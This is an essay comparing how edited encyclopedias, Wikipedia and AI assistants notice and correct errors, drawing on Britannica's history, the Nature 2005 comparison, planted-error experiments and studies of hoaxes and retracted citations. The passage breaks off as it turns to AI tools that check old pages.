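# Error correction when one AI system is society's default reference source

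## What a reference source needs in order to correct its errors

A reference source is a work or system that people consult to settle a question without investigating it themselves. For most of the twentieth century, people used printed encyclopedias, dictionaries, atlases and almanacs, and usually more than one of them, since the set at home and the set in the library often came from different publishers. After 2001, Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia written by volunteers, took over much of this role. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and many people now ask an AI assistant, which writes an answer to each question as it is asked.

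Printed volumes, websites that anyone can edit and AI models all contain mistakes. Careful writing prevents some of them. The rest remain until somebody finds them and has the means to fix them, and those means differ greatly among the three. The difference would matter most if a single AI system became society's default source, the one that most people consult first, usually without checking another.

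### Four kinds of source

An edited encyclopedia, such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, has staff who commission articles, check them and publish them under the firm's name. A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. The size of Wikipedia, the best-known wiki, gives some idea of how much checking it needs. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reported more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, and more than 600,000 account holders who had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. In 2024, Wikipedia received an average of 5.7 edits per second. Nearly 40% of them came from bots, which are programs that Wikipedia has approved for chores such as fixing links and undoing vandalism.

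An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, gives answers and has no pages to correct. An AI-written encyclopedia has pages, but a model writes them. The main example is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, by DiResta, who studies online propaganda and is a sharp critic of the project, describes the site soon after launch. It had 855,279 articles, no human editors, no discussion pages, and a box for sending suggestions to the chatbot. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) is also sharply critical. It argues that open editing under shared principles leads to greater accuracy over time, and that AI can at best imitate this process. That may be right, but settling it requires evidence of how well each process removes errors.

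### Five steps and one wrong date

Correcting an error takes five steps: noticing it, reporting it to a person or system able to act, deciding whether the report is right, repairing the source, and then updating the copies others have made and informing the readers who took away the wrong version.

Suppose a town's iron bridge opened in 1897, but a reference source gives the year as 1879 because a writer swapped two digits. A local historian who owns the programme from the opening ceremony notices the mistake. If the source is a printed encyclopedia, she writes to the publisher, an editor checks her evidence and agrees, and the next printing has 1897. Older copies still have 1879, and so does a tourist leaflet whose author relied on one of them. On a wiki, the historian can report, decide and repair at once by changing the page herself, though another volunteer may undo the change if she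 gives no evidence. If the source is an AI assistant, she can tell it that the year is wrong, and it may well agree and apologise, but the next person to ask may still get 1879. The operator, the company that trains the model and runs the service, has the power to repair the error.

Each step has its own requirement. Noticing an error requires something to compare the claim with, such as a document, a memory or a second source, so a reader who consults only one source may have nothing to check 1879 against. Reporting it requires somewhere to send the report. Deciding whether to accept the correction requires evidence and some authority. This step also protects the source from bad corrections, because a process that accepted every report within seconds would let a prankster change 1897 back to 1879 just as fast. Repair requires the technical ability to change one part of the source without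 damaging others. The last step is the easiest to forget because it happens outside the source, often among people who never learn that the error was repaired.

DiResta's Grokipedia entry falsely stated that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She noticed the error because the entry was about her. She flagged it to the chatbot, and about two weeks later the text changed, but she could not see what happened in between. She wrote that on Grokipedia it is unclear whether the bot considers user reports, whereas on Wikipedia she could have argued with human editors and appealed. Changing the entry also did not correct the Congressional record, which the same false claim had entered earlier through written testimony.

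### Errors of fact and errors of value

The bridge date and the 22 million tweets are factual errors, which are statements in a reference source that evidence shows to be false or out of date. A reference source can also contain value errors, which are mistaken or unjustified moral or evaluative judgements that appear in its statements or in its selection and wording. An encyclopedia entry that presents slavery as a benefit to enslaved people contains a value error, even if every date and figure in the entry is correct. Selection can produce a value error even when no single sentence is objectionable. For example, an entry on a colonial war might give a paragraph to each officer who died on one side and a single rounded number for the dead on the other.

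Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be true or false the way dates can. Either way, a moral judgement can be an error because it can be unjustified. It may rest on a false belief, or conflict with principles that the people who hold it apply everywhere else.

Some disputes are only partly factual, such as those over which publications to trust. DiResta relays an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who found that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations go to sources that Wikipedia's editors class as "deprecated" or "generally unreliable". Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its leading critics, replies in effect that the classification itself is wrong, because he thinks partisan bias decides which news outlets the editors accept. Anyone can check how often an outlet has printed false stories and whether it retracted them.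 But that record can't settle how much space to give a view that most specialists reject, or whether leaving out a true claim is worse than printing a false one. A correction process that handles only factual questions will leave these unresolved.

### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant's answer is harder to correct than a page because it has up to three ingredients, and the reader often cannot tell which one the mistake came from.

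The first ingredient is the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A large model has many billions of them. During training, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment of a word from what came before, and a procedure adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights contain no entry on the bridge that an editor could open. If most of the training text that mentions the bridge has the wrong year, the weights will tend to make 1879 a more probable continuation than 1897.

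A model's training cutoff is the date after which its operators added no text to its training data. If the cutoff fell in January and a town corrected its website in March, the model's weights will reflect the old website for as long as people use that model.

The second ingredient, retrieval, can give the model information from after its training cutoff. When someone asks a question, the assistant looks up documents, usually by web search, and the model uses them to compose its answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes them as syntheses of supporting web content, closer to retrieval than to a chatbot that draws on its weights alone. With retrieval, a correction on the town's website can reach readers without anyone retraining the model, provided that the search finds the corrected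 page rather than an old copy.

The third ingredient is the operator instructions, or system prompt, which the operator places before every conversation to steer the model. Most of this text typically concerns tone, format and what to refuse. An operator could correct a fact for all users at once by adding a line such as "The bridge opened in 1897", but there are far too many facts for this to work as a general method.

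### Survival time and audience

The harm from an error grows with its survival time (how long it stays in a source before someone removes it) and with the number of people who see it before then. The two are connected because readers are also the people who notice errors.

Suppose that each reader has the same small chance *p* of noticing the error and reporting it usefully, that *r* people read it each day, and that the repair comes *d* days after the first report. On average the number of people who read the error is then about

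1/*p* + *r* × *d*

The number of people who read an error before it is fixed has two parts. The first is the number who read it up to the first useful report. Audience size doesn't affect this number, because a popular source gets its first report sooner but after the same number of readers. The second is the number who read the error while the report waits for a decision and a repair, and it grows in direct proportion to the audience.

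Suppose each reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching and reporting the error, and the repair comes one day after the first report. On a page with 200 readers a day, the first report takes about 25 days to arrive, and roughly 5,200 people see the wrong year. With a million readers a day, the first report arrives in about seven minutes, but another million people see the error before the repair. If the repair has to wait 90 days for a new version of the model, 90 million see it in that time. These numbers are made up, and real readers do not all have the same chance of catching a mistake. Still, the formula shows that for a source with a very large audience, it matters how long a repair takes after a report and whether readers have anything to check an answer against. If they have nothing, *p* falls towards zero, and the number of people who see the error before the first report grows without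 limit.

Exposure is only a proxy for harm, because a wrong dose of a medicine can kill the first person who relies on it, while a wrong year for a bridge might only lose someone a point in a quiz.

### How near the single default is

No AI system is yet the default source for a whole society, though the largest have audiences on the scale of Wikipedia's. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, uses a figure of 5.5 billion internet users in its draft plan for 2026–27, so OpenAI's total is a little over a fifth of them. The same plan puts Wikipedia's readership at about 1.5 billion a month, using devices as a proxy for people.

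The best evidence that one assistant dominates comes from OpenAI itself. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, the company stated that it had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. Its lead may have narrowed since. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives the figure for the previous October as 650 million. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly count. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached its first billion users later than it had hoped, as competition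 grew.

User counts also include people who want help with an email or a piece of code and never look anything up. Wikipedia's traffic is a more direct sign of a change in how people settle questions. According to Seets and colleagues, the Wikimedia Foundation found in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and it attributed the decline to generative AI and AI search summaries.

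That attribution is open to dispute, since many things changed in those years. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of one change, Google's AI Overviews. Google made these summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025, so the paper compares search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Between May 2024 and the end of that year, when the data stop, the English articles lost 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect where a summary appeared was probably larger, because only around 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

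The drop is larger over a longer period. Visits to Wikipedia fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb cited in an essay in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce. The essay questions whether AI summaries explain the drop and suggests a generational change instead. The Foundation calls the decline in search traffic structural. It aims to keep the drop in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December 2026, according to a guide to its plan in The Signpost. Fewer visits mean fewer people who might spot a mistake, and perhaps eventually fewer contributors.

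Even after a loss of 8% or 23%, Wikipedia has an enormous readership, and much of what people read elsewhere comes from it. The Foundation estimates that 5 billion people encounter its content in some form, mostly through reuse by others. The estimate is rough because it relies largely on Google's share of the search market, but if reuse is anywhere near that scale, a correction on Wikipedia has to reach many copies.

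Competition between assistants is also evidence against a single default. People can use more than one, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted in both companies' totals, so we can't tell from the totals how many people rely on a single assistant. Those who do already lack a second source, whatever their neighbours use. As long as their neighbours use something else, a disagreement about the bridge can still come up in conversation and lead someone to check the town's records. How often that happens depends on whether the rival assistants make different mistakes, and models from different companies share more errors than would be expected by chance.

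## How edited encyclopedias correct errors

An edited encyclopedia tries to catch errors before publication. An editor commissions an article from a specialist, who often signs it. Staff check the draft against other sources and edit it for length and clarity, and a proofreader reads it again before printing. *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica's defence of its accuracy, says that the firm works with thousands of contributors and advisers and that more than 110 Nobel laureates have written for it. It also insists that editors must confirm what experts tell them, since experts make mistakes too.

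If a fact-checker catches the wrong year for the iron bridge in a draft, no reader sees the error or copies it into a leaflet. Signed articles also give critics a particular person to argue with. But very few people check the draft. A fact-checker in Chicago can't know the history of every town, and the local historian who could spot a mistake doesn't see the article until it is in print.

After publication, correction depends largely on letters from readers, and the editor who weighs them may consult the author or an outside adviser. The Britannica defence, which prints the firm's answers to dozens of criticisms, includes examples of such consultation. When a reviewer objected to a paragraph on transistors, the author, Christopher Saint of IBM, disagreed, and the firm kept the paragraph. It also kept a passage on kin selection after the passage's author, the biologist Francisco Ayala, insisted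 that the reviewer was wrong. An author knows the subject but also has the most reason to deny a mistake.

If the editor accepts a correction to a printed work, the publisher can issue an erratum (a notice giving the correct text), change the page in the next printing, or wait for a new edition. None of these alters the sets already sold, and people keep encyclopedias for decades. The first volume of Britannica's ninth edition (1875–89) contained pages of mathematics purporting to show that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, according to The Spectator's *Exploding the EB* (1964). The edition sold for more than 25 years with no revisions between printings.

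Britannica adopted a faster method, "continuous revision", in 1933. According to Wikipedia's article *Encyclopædia Britannica*, this meant reprinting the set continually and updating every article on a schedule. The firm announced the end of the printed set in 2012. Online, a correction can reach every reader as soon as an editor makes it, but readers still have to wait for someone on the staff to do so.

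### Einbinder and the 666 old articles

Continuous revision could leave known errors in place. Harvey Einbinder, a consulting physicist, read in the 1958 Britannica that Galileo had dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Lane Cooper, a professor, had shown in 1935 that the story was fiction, as a review in The New York Review of Books explained in January 1964. The publisher was supposed to update the encyclopedia continuously, but the story was still there 23 years after Cooper refuted it.

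Einbinder then examined 90 articles in depth and published a list of their errors and outdated statements in a Columbia University magazine. The Wikipedia volunteer llywrch recounts what followed in *The Myth of the Britannica, by Harvey Einbinder* (2010). Britannica's management replied in 1960 that Einbinder had picked out the few articles that editorial review had missed. He answered in 1964 with a 390-page book that listed 666 articles Britannica had carried over unchanged from the editions completed in 1889 and 1911. His examples of outdated information included an entry that gave quill pens as the main use of feathers and another in which camels stored water in their humps.

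Management had a point. A critic who looks for bad articles can't tell us what share of all the articles are bad, and 666 is a small number in a work with tens of thousands of entries. An old article also isn't necessarily wrong. But the list showed that the schedule had missed some articles for half a century or more, and the editors could use it to decide which articles to check.

According to llywrch, Einbinder checked the 1964 printing of the Encyclopaedia Britannica and found that the editors had lightly revised some of the articles he had criticised and thoroughly revised a few, but had left far more unchanged. The errors had been noticed and reported about as well as they could be, with a detailed list and national press coverage, but the process stalled when the editors had to decide what to correct and make the changes. The New York Review said the directors should have paid Einbinder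 a consultant's fee instead of fighting him for years.

Einbinder blamed commerce. In the late 1950s Britannica paid its writers two cents a word, the same rate as in 1929, while a district sales manager earned about $70,000 a year. llywrch thought a non-profit publisher would have had much the same trouble, because revising an article takes more labour than leaving it alone. This is a fair amendment, since the non-profit encyclopedia Einbinder proposed would also have needed money for revisions.

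Britannica did not get a thorough revision until its fifteenth edition, in the mid-1970s. Wolfe, in *Essays, New & Selected*, describes it as the first new edition in 45 years and puts its cost at $32 million. Einbinder reviewed this edition too and found many of the same shortcomings.

Some of the old text has outlasted the printed set. Wikipedia's volunteers imported thousands of articles from the 1911 edition, often changing only the style. llywrch warns that the errors came with them, and presumably some of the moral assumptions of 1911 did too. According to the notice of Einbinder's book in Kirkus Reviews, he wanted each article to carry a date as well as a signature. Until an article was revised, a reader who saw "1889" under it would have known to look for something newer.

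### How "dord" got in and out of the dictionary

Dictionaries go through a similar editorial process, and one of their best-known errors is unusually well documented. Brewster, an editor at Merriam-Webster, recounts it for the company in *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary*. On 31 July 1931, a chemistry consultant sent in a slip for the second edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary* that read "D or d", meaning that either letter could stand for density. Slips for new words had spaces between all the letters to leave room for stress marks, so whoever handled this one took it for a word, "dord", and marked it for bold type. Another editor added a pronunciation, and in 1934 the dictionary came out with "dord" as a term in physics and chemistry meaning density.

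Several people were in a position to catch the error. The pronunciation editor was responsible for how a word sounded, not whether it existed. An etymologist, who traces the origins of words, would have been the natural person to object, but Philip Gove, who edited the dictionary's third edition, found no evidence that the etymologist had the chance. The remaining check was a proofreader, who was less alert than usual at that moment, according to Gove's account as quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes. Having several checkers offers less protection than their number suggests when each assumes that someone earlier has settled the basic question.

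An editor noticed in 1939 that the entry had no etymology and wrote a slip marked "Imperative, urgent!" asking for a correction in the next printing. Brewster says the change wasn't made until 1947, but doesn't say why. By some accounts, copies without the word began to appear in 1940, though other copies still had it. By Brewster's date, the error lasted about 13 years, eight of them after the publisher knew about it.

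Readers were little help in catching the error, because people look up words they have met and nobody had met "dord". For the same reason, it probably did almost no harm. But Snopes reports that the word spread to the dictionaries of careless compilers and kept turning up there for years. The urgent slip of 1939 could not have reached those compilers.

### The *Nature* comparison of 2005

Einbinder and "dord" show how particular errors survived, but not how many errors an edited encyclopedia has. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a December 2005 article by Jim Giles in the science journal Nature, reported an attempt to count them. The journal's news staff chose 50 scientific subjects, took the entries on each from the websites of Britannica and Wikipedia, and sent each pair to an expert without saying which was which. They asked the experts to identify factual errors, critical omissions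 and misleading statements, and got 42 usable reviews. The staff then turned the experts' comments into counts.

The reviewers found 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as a misunderstanding of an important concept. *Nature* concluded that Wikipedia's science entries were close to Britannica's in accuracy.

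Britannica demanded a retraction. It said the two encyclopedias were not close, since Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies, and it attacked the way the journal had prepared the texts. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and then listed omissions that the rest of the article covered. Other reviewers received entries from old yearbooks or from Britannica's encyclopedia for students. For the aldol reaction in organic chemistry, the journal's staff had joined passages from two articles with a linking clause of their own. Britannica also complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer had called the spelling "Crotone" an error, though it is the modern name of the Italian town. Britannica considered many other supposed errors to be editorial choices, such as leaving the chemical equation out of an article on how industry makes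 ammonia.

The journal refused to retract. Nature (2006) replied that it had set out to compare websites, that Britannica's own site returned yearbook and student entries for some subjects, and that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias. In a later, longer reply, Nature accepted that the joined text on the aldol reaction may have confused the reviewer, but noted that two of the four inaccuracies there were plain errors of fact and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points.

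*Nature*'s main argument was that the reviewers didn't know which text was which, so their mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally. That rules out favouritism by the reviewers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about excerpts, because the staff who prepared them knew where they came from. Even evenly spread mistakes can also distort a comparison. If 50 of the points against each encyclopedia were false alarms, the true counts would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have had about 50% more errors instead of a third more. The study is good evidence that a typical science entry in either work had more than one thing wrong with it, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap.

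We also can't learn much from it about other subjects. Wikipedia's article on its own reliability lists later comparisons with conflicting results. A 2008 paper on nine historical entries put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, compared with 95 to 96% for edited works. In 2007, the German magazine *Stern* commissioned a comparison of 50 articles in the German Wikipedia and the Brockhaus encyclopedia, which found Wikipedia more accurate.

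The comparison also gave both encyclopedias a list of errors to fix. *Nature* released the list more than a week after the article, and by then Wikipedia's volunteers had already fixed at least 15 of the mistakes. They declared the work complete on 25 January 2006, 42 days after the article was published, having changed 38 articles. The reviewers had found no errors in the other four. These figures are the volunteers' own, from The Signpost's *Errors identified by Nature reportedly all fixed* (2006), and they describe errors that had just been widely publicized, as ordinary errors are not.

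Britannica's staff and advisers went through the list as well, and the firm says it corrected every genuine inaccuracy and important omission. For instance, it withdrew a statement that several thousand people take part in judging Nobel Prize nominees. It gave no dates for most of these corrections, so we can't compare its speed with Wikipedia's. The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006) relays reports that the firm emailed 5,000 customers about its rebuttal and planned half-page newspaper advertisements.

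The only hint about how quickly Britannica usually corrects errors is an anecdote. In a comment under llywrch's review, a Wikipedia contributor called HaeB wrote that an error he had added to a public list of Britannica's mistakes in October 2005 was still in the online edition in November 2010. He said Britannica had fixed other errors on the list much sooner, and guessed that the delay depended on who had to authorise the change.

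### What readers gained from rival works

A publisher has little reason to advertise its own mistakes, but its competitors have reason to do so. Robert McHenry, a former editor of Britannica, wrote in 2004 that Wikipedia's entry on Alexander Hamilton was what one might expect of a high-school student. Britannica told *Nature* that its own studies of Wikipedia had found numerous flaws. Wikipedia's volunteers maintained the list on which HaeB had posted the error.

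Rivals were useful even when they weren't attacking one another. The 1958 Britannica stated as fact that Galileo had dropped weights from the tower, while the *Columbia Encyclopedia* had only "Some say that he demonstrated this from the Leaning Tower of Pisa." Anyone who read both had a reason to look further, even without knowing about Cooper's book. Outsiders such as Einbinder exposed many of the errors, and they could check an encyclopedia against other published works.

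Sometimes the comparison showed that the experts were unsure too. *Nature*'s reviewer for the entries on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, the historian Michael Gordin, faulted Britannica for calling Mendeleev the 17th child and Wikipedia for calling him the 14th, on the grounds that he was the 13th surviving child. The New York Times then found that Gordin's own book also listed Mendeleev as the 14th, which Gordin attributed to a typographical error. Britannica's replacement article says that scholars disagree over whether he was the 13th or the 14th. A reader with only the old Britannica would not have known that the number was in doubt.

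A second source adds less when its editors haven't done their own checking, and often they hadn't. *Ghost Words* (Pearce, 1986) retells the history of "abacot", supposedly a cap of state that English kings once wore. The word began in a chronicle as a misprint of "bicocket", a kind of peaked cap. Later writers copied the misprint and altered it further, until a glossary defined it and one dictionary after another adopted it. For generations, a reader who doubted the word could find it in a second dictionary too. Webster's listed it as a misspelling in 1909 and dropped it in 1934, in the same edition that introduced another erroneous word, "dord".

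## How Wikipedia corrects errors

On most Wikipedia pages, a change goes live as soon as someone saves it, without an editor's approval. A false statement therefore reaches readers at once and stays until a volunteer looks at it and knows enough to doubt it.

### The path of a false edit

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the iron bridge correctly gives 1897 and a prankster changes the year to 1879. The edit appears immediately on the recent-changes page, a running list of every edit to every article. Bots read this list and undo obvious vandalism, such as a paragraph of obscenities, often within seconds. Two swapped digits look like an ordinary correction, so a bot probably won't undo the change.

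Experienced volunteers also read the list, as part of the routine checking that Wikipedians call patrol. They check new articles most systematically. Since November 2007, each new article has gone onto a special page where trusted volunteers mark it as legitimate or flag it as suspicious. Checking every edit to existing articles is a much bigger job. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* that, at half a minute per edit, checking all 280,000 daily edits once would have taken about 28,000 people working five minutes a day.

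An edit that patrollers miss may still show up on someone's watchlist, a list of articles that an account holder has chosen to follow. A volunteer who wrote half the bridge article probably has it on hers. She notices the changed year, checks it against the cited source, and reverts the edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. This takes a click or two because Wikipedia keeps every past version. It also shows when each change happened and which account or internet address it came from.

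If the prankster puts 1879 back, the volunteer can warn him and explain her evidence on the article's talk page, where editors discuss its contents. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, can block him from editing. If several people keep making the same change, the administrator can protect the page instead, so that new and anonymous users can't edit it for a while.

People can use Wikipedia's public edit history to trace misleading edits long after they were made, but it can take years for someone to do so. In March 2020, a writer for The Signpost used it to reconstruct how people had removed or buried accurate statements about the crimes of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails released in November 2025 showed Epstein and the people he hired planning such edits, according to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2025). One of the people he hired had told him in December 2010,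 almost ten years before the reconstruction, that his entry was now "pretty tame".

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a reader who notices an error, like the local historian, can also fix it. Most readers never do. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the top 0.1% of editors by number of edits, about 4,200 people, had written 44% of the words that readers saw. They also report that in January 2006 somebody deleted the entire text of an article called "Message". The page stayed empty for 35 hours and received about 120,000 views. The missing text was obvious, but the tens of thousands of people who saw the page may not have included a single Wikipedia editor.

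A reader who does make a correction may also see another volunteer undo it. *A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) examined about 1.4 million edits by registered users and found that an edit was more likely to be undone if it removed words written by currently active editors, whatever the edit's quality or the editor's experience. Wikipedia officially discourages people from treating articles as their own property, but the historian may still have an easier time correcting a sentence whose author left years ago than one whose author is watching the page.

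### What happened to planted errors

The most direct way to test this system is to insert false statements and time their removal. Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, did this in 2004. Posing as "Dr. al-Halawi", a visiting lecturer in law at Oxford, he added 13 errors to various articles, including claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. He expected some of the errors to last for a while, but Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that volunteers removed them all within three hours.

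This is less impressive than it sounds, because one account made all 13 errors. Anyone who caught one could open the list of other edits by "Dr. al-Halawi" and check those too, so a single catch might have led to the removal of all 13.

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) reports a test by the philosopher P. D. Magnus. In November and December 2007, he added short "fibs" to articles about philosophers, spreading them out to make it harder to get from one to the next. According to Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, volunteers corrected between a third and a half of the fibs within 48 hours, with a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes. They took about twice as long to correct less prominent articles.

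In *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, Magnus also listed every fib and what happened to it. Of 36 false claims, volunteers reverted 15, marked three as needing a citation, and left 18 alone. His precautions didn't entirely work. One editor removed his inventions about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green about five hours after he added each one, and another removed three more in a row. According to Anderson, editors looking for vandalism fixed 20 to 25% of the fibs, so the correction rate for a truly isolated error was probably lower than 15 in 36.

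Editors also removed some falsehoods by luck. One deleted a fib about Martin Heidegger's nickname at Freiburg because it gave too much weight to something trivial, apparently without suspecting that it was untrue. A claim that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol lasted for 52 hours. Then an unrelated vandal added sexual nonsense to the article, and the volunteer who removed it noticed the false claim two minutes later.

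Fifteen years on, Magnus repeated the experiment. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), he reports "surprisingly similar results".

*Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes Gregory Kohs's account of putting false information into 30 Wikipedia articles. In 63% of cases, it lasted for weeks or months. He claimed, for example, that pain from inflammation comes from the body's release of rhyolite, which is a volcanic rock. That claim and two others together had more than 125,000 views in a little over six weeks.

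Kohs had removed his errors from eight of the articles when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then restored the falsehoods, on the theory that editors should undo a blocked user's edits on sight. That rule saves a lot of time with vandals, but it depends only on who made an edit, so following it can also undo corrections.

Kohs chose the articles and wrote the errors himself, and his sample of 30 was small, so we shouldn't treat 63% as a general rate. But his result fits with Magnus's. Half of Magnus's fibs were untouched when he ended his experiment after two days, and Kohs's result suggests that many errors of this kind would have stayed much longer.

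### What the edit history shows

Planted errors are artificial, and researchers can't plant very many. Priedhorsky and colleagues instead used Wikipedia's own records of about 58 million edits, up to October 2006. They counted a version of a page as damaged if somebody later reverted it with a comment such as "revert vandalism" or with a tool made for reverting vandalism. They then used traffic data to estimate how many people had opened the damaged version before it was reverted.

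"Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia" reports 2.1 million incidents of damage to articles. Volunteers and bots repaired 42% of them within about one view, so almost nobody saw them. 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 0.75%, nearly 16,000 incidents, lasted for more than 1,000. Damaged pages made up 0.37% of all views over the period studied. That share grew exponentially until the middle of 2006, then fell sharply when bots that repair vandalism came into wide use.

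These figures measure only how quickly people repaired the damage they recognised. A wrong date that nobody ever reverted doesn't count as damage in this data. This limitation matters most for false information. Three judges sorted 308 of the incidents by type and classed about a fifth as misinformation. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought this might be the most harmful kind, since people usually open a page to learn about a subject they don't already understand. In one case, an apparently well-meaning editor changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" made sense in that article, and spotting the error required a good knowledge of Japanese.

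Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles, each about an invented person, place or event. Such hoaxes are easier to identify than many other errors. Volunteers patrolled 80% of all new articles within an hour of their creation. They flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day, but 1% went unflagged for more than a year.

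The 8% of hoaxes that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. If the risk of discovery had stayed at 92% a day, only about one hoax in 48 million would have lasted a week, but 6% did.

This probably has two causes. Editors catch the clumsiest hoaxes first, so the ones that remain are well made. Patrollers also see new articles routinely, while a hoax in an older article remains until a visitor happens to know better.

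The traffic to these pages shows how much the quality of a hoax matters. If every reader had the same chance of exposing a hoax, as in the made-up figures for the bridge, popular and obscure hoaxes would collect about as many views before discovery. Kumar and colleagues tested this idea and rejected it. Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to get caught a little sooner, but the ones that survived longest also had the most total views, and 24 of them had more than 10,000. Successful hoaxes were nearly twice as long as genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. People who were shown one hoax and one genuine article, and couldn't look anything up, picked out the hoax only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

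Volunteers seem to rely on appearances too. They flagged another 960 articles as hoaxes but cleared them after discussion, and these articles tended to have few links and little of the usual Wikipedia formatting. Any genuine article they deleted by mistake would be among the 21,218 hoaxes in the data, so we can't tell from the paper how often that happened.

Kumar and colleagues could study only the hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, so the true share of long-lived ones must be higher than 1%. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", which never happened, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for about five years before it was exposed in 2012. Alan MacMasters, the supposed Victorian inventor of the toaster, had an article for more than a decade, according to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*. By the time editors remove such a hoax, journalists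 and authors may have repeated it.

False statements within genuine articles are harder to study, because Wikipedia has no label for them. A 2013 opinion piece in The Signpost suggests that they are more likely to last if they cite a source. Volunteers often remove an unsourced claim quickly, or at least tag it. But if the claim cites a real book that doesn't support it, or a book that doesn't exist, a passing editor who isn't an expert is very unlikely to find out, because checking would mean getting hold of the book.

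All of these measurements indicate that Wikipedia is much better at catching new errors than long-standing ones. Most corrections happen within hours, while the edit is still near the top of someone's list of recent changes.

### Errors that arrive without an edit

A statement can also become wrong without any edit to the page, for example when a town demolishes a bridge or a journal retracts a paper that an article relies on. Nothing new then appears on the recent-changes page or in editors' watchlists.

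Each retraction has a date, so retracted papers can be used to measure how long Wikipedia takes to correct an error. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of such papers on the English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without any warning in the text, while the remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. For citations that predated the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. It ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences.

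The delay is partly due to Shi and colleagues counting a correction only when an editor removed the citation or added a visible warning to the body of the article. A program called RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with a database of retractions and puts a notice next to any match in the list of references, where many readers never look. Citations that the bot had flagged were corrected sooner, so its notices seem to help, though a person still has to work out what the retraction means for the sentence that relied on the paper. Volunteers also have to keep the bot running. It had evidently stopped for a time before The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2024) announced that it was "back to life".

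Papers that other scientists cited heavily took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a well-regarded source. The conclusions of these papers may well have spread the furthest.

How much harm this does is debatable. Articles with uncorrected citations had received more than 250 million views by October 2024, but most of those visitors probably never read the affected sentence, and a sentence can be true even if the paper behind it was bad. Laura Kurek, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. Shi replied that this only reflects how rare retractions are in science generally, and he is right that the percentage doesn't measure how quickly citations are corrected. The uncorrected articles can also end up in AI training data.

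### AI as a checker of old pages

Volunteers have little reason to reread an article that nobody has edited for years, but a program can do so at any time, and several groups have tried using AI models for this. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes SIDE, a 2023 system that learned from the references in Wikipedia's best articles and flags citations in other articles that look weak.

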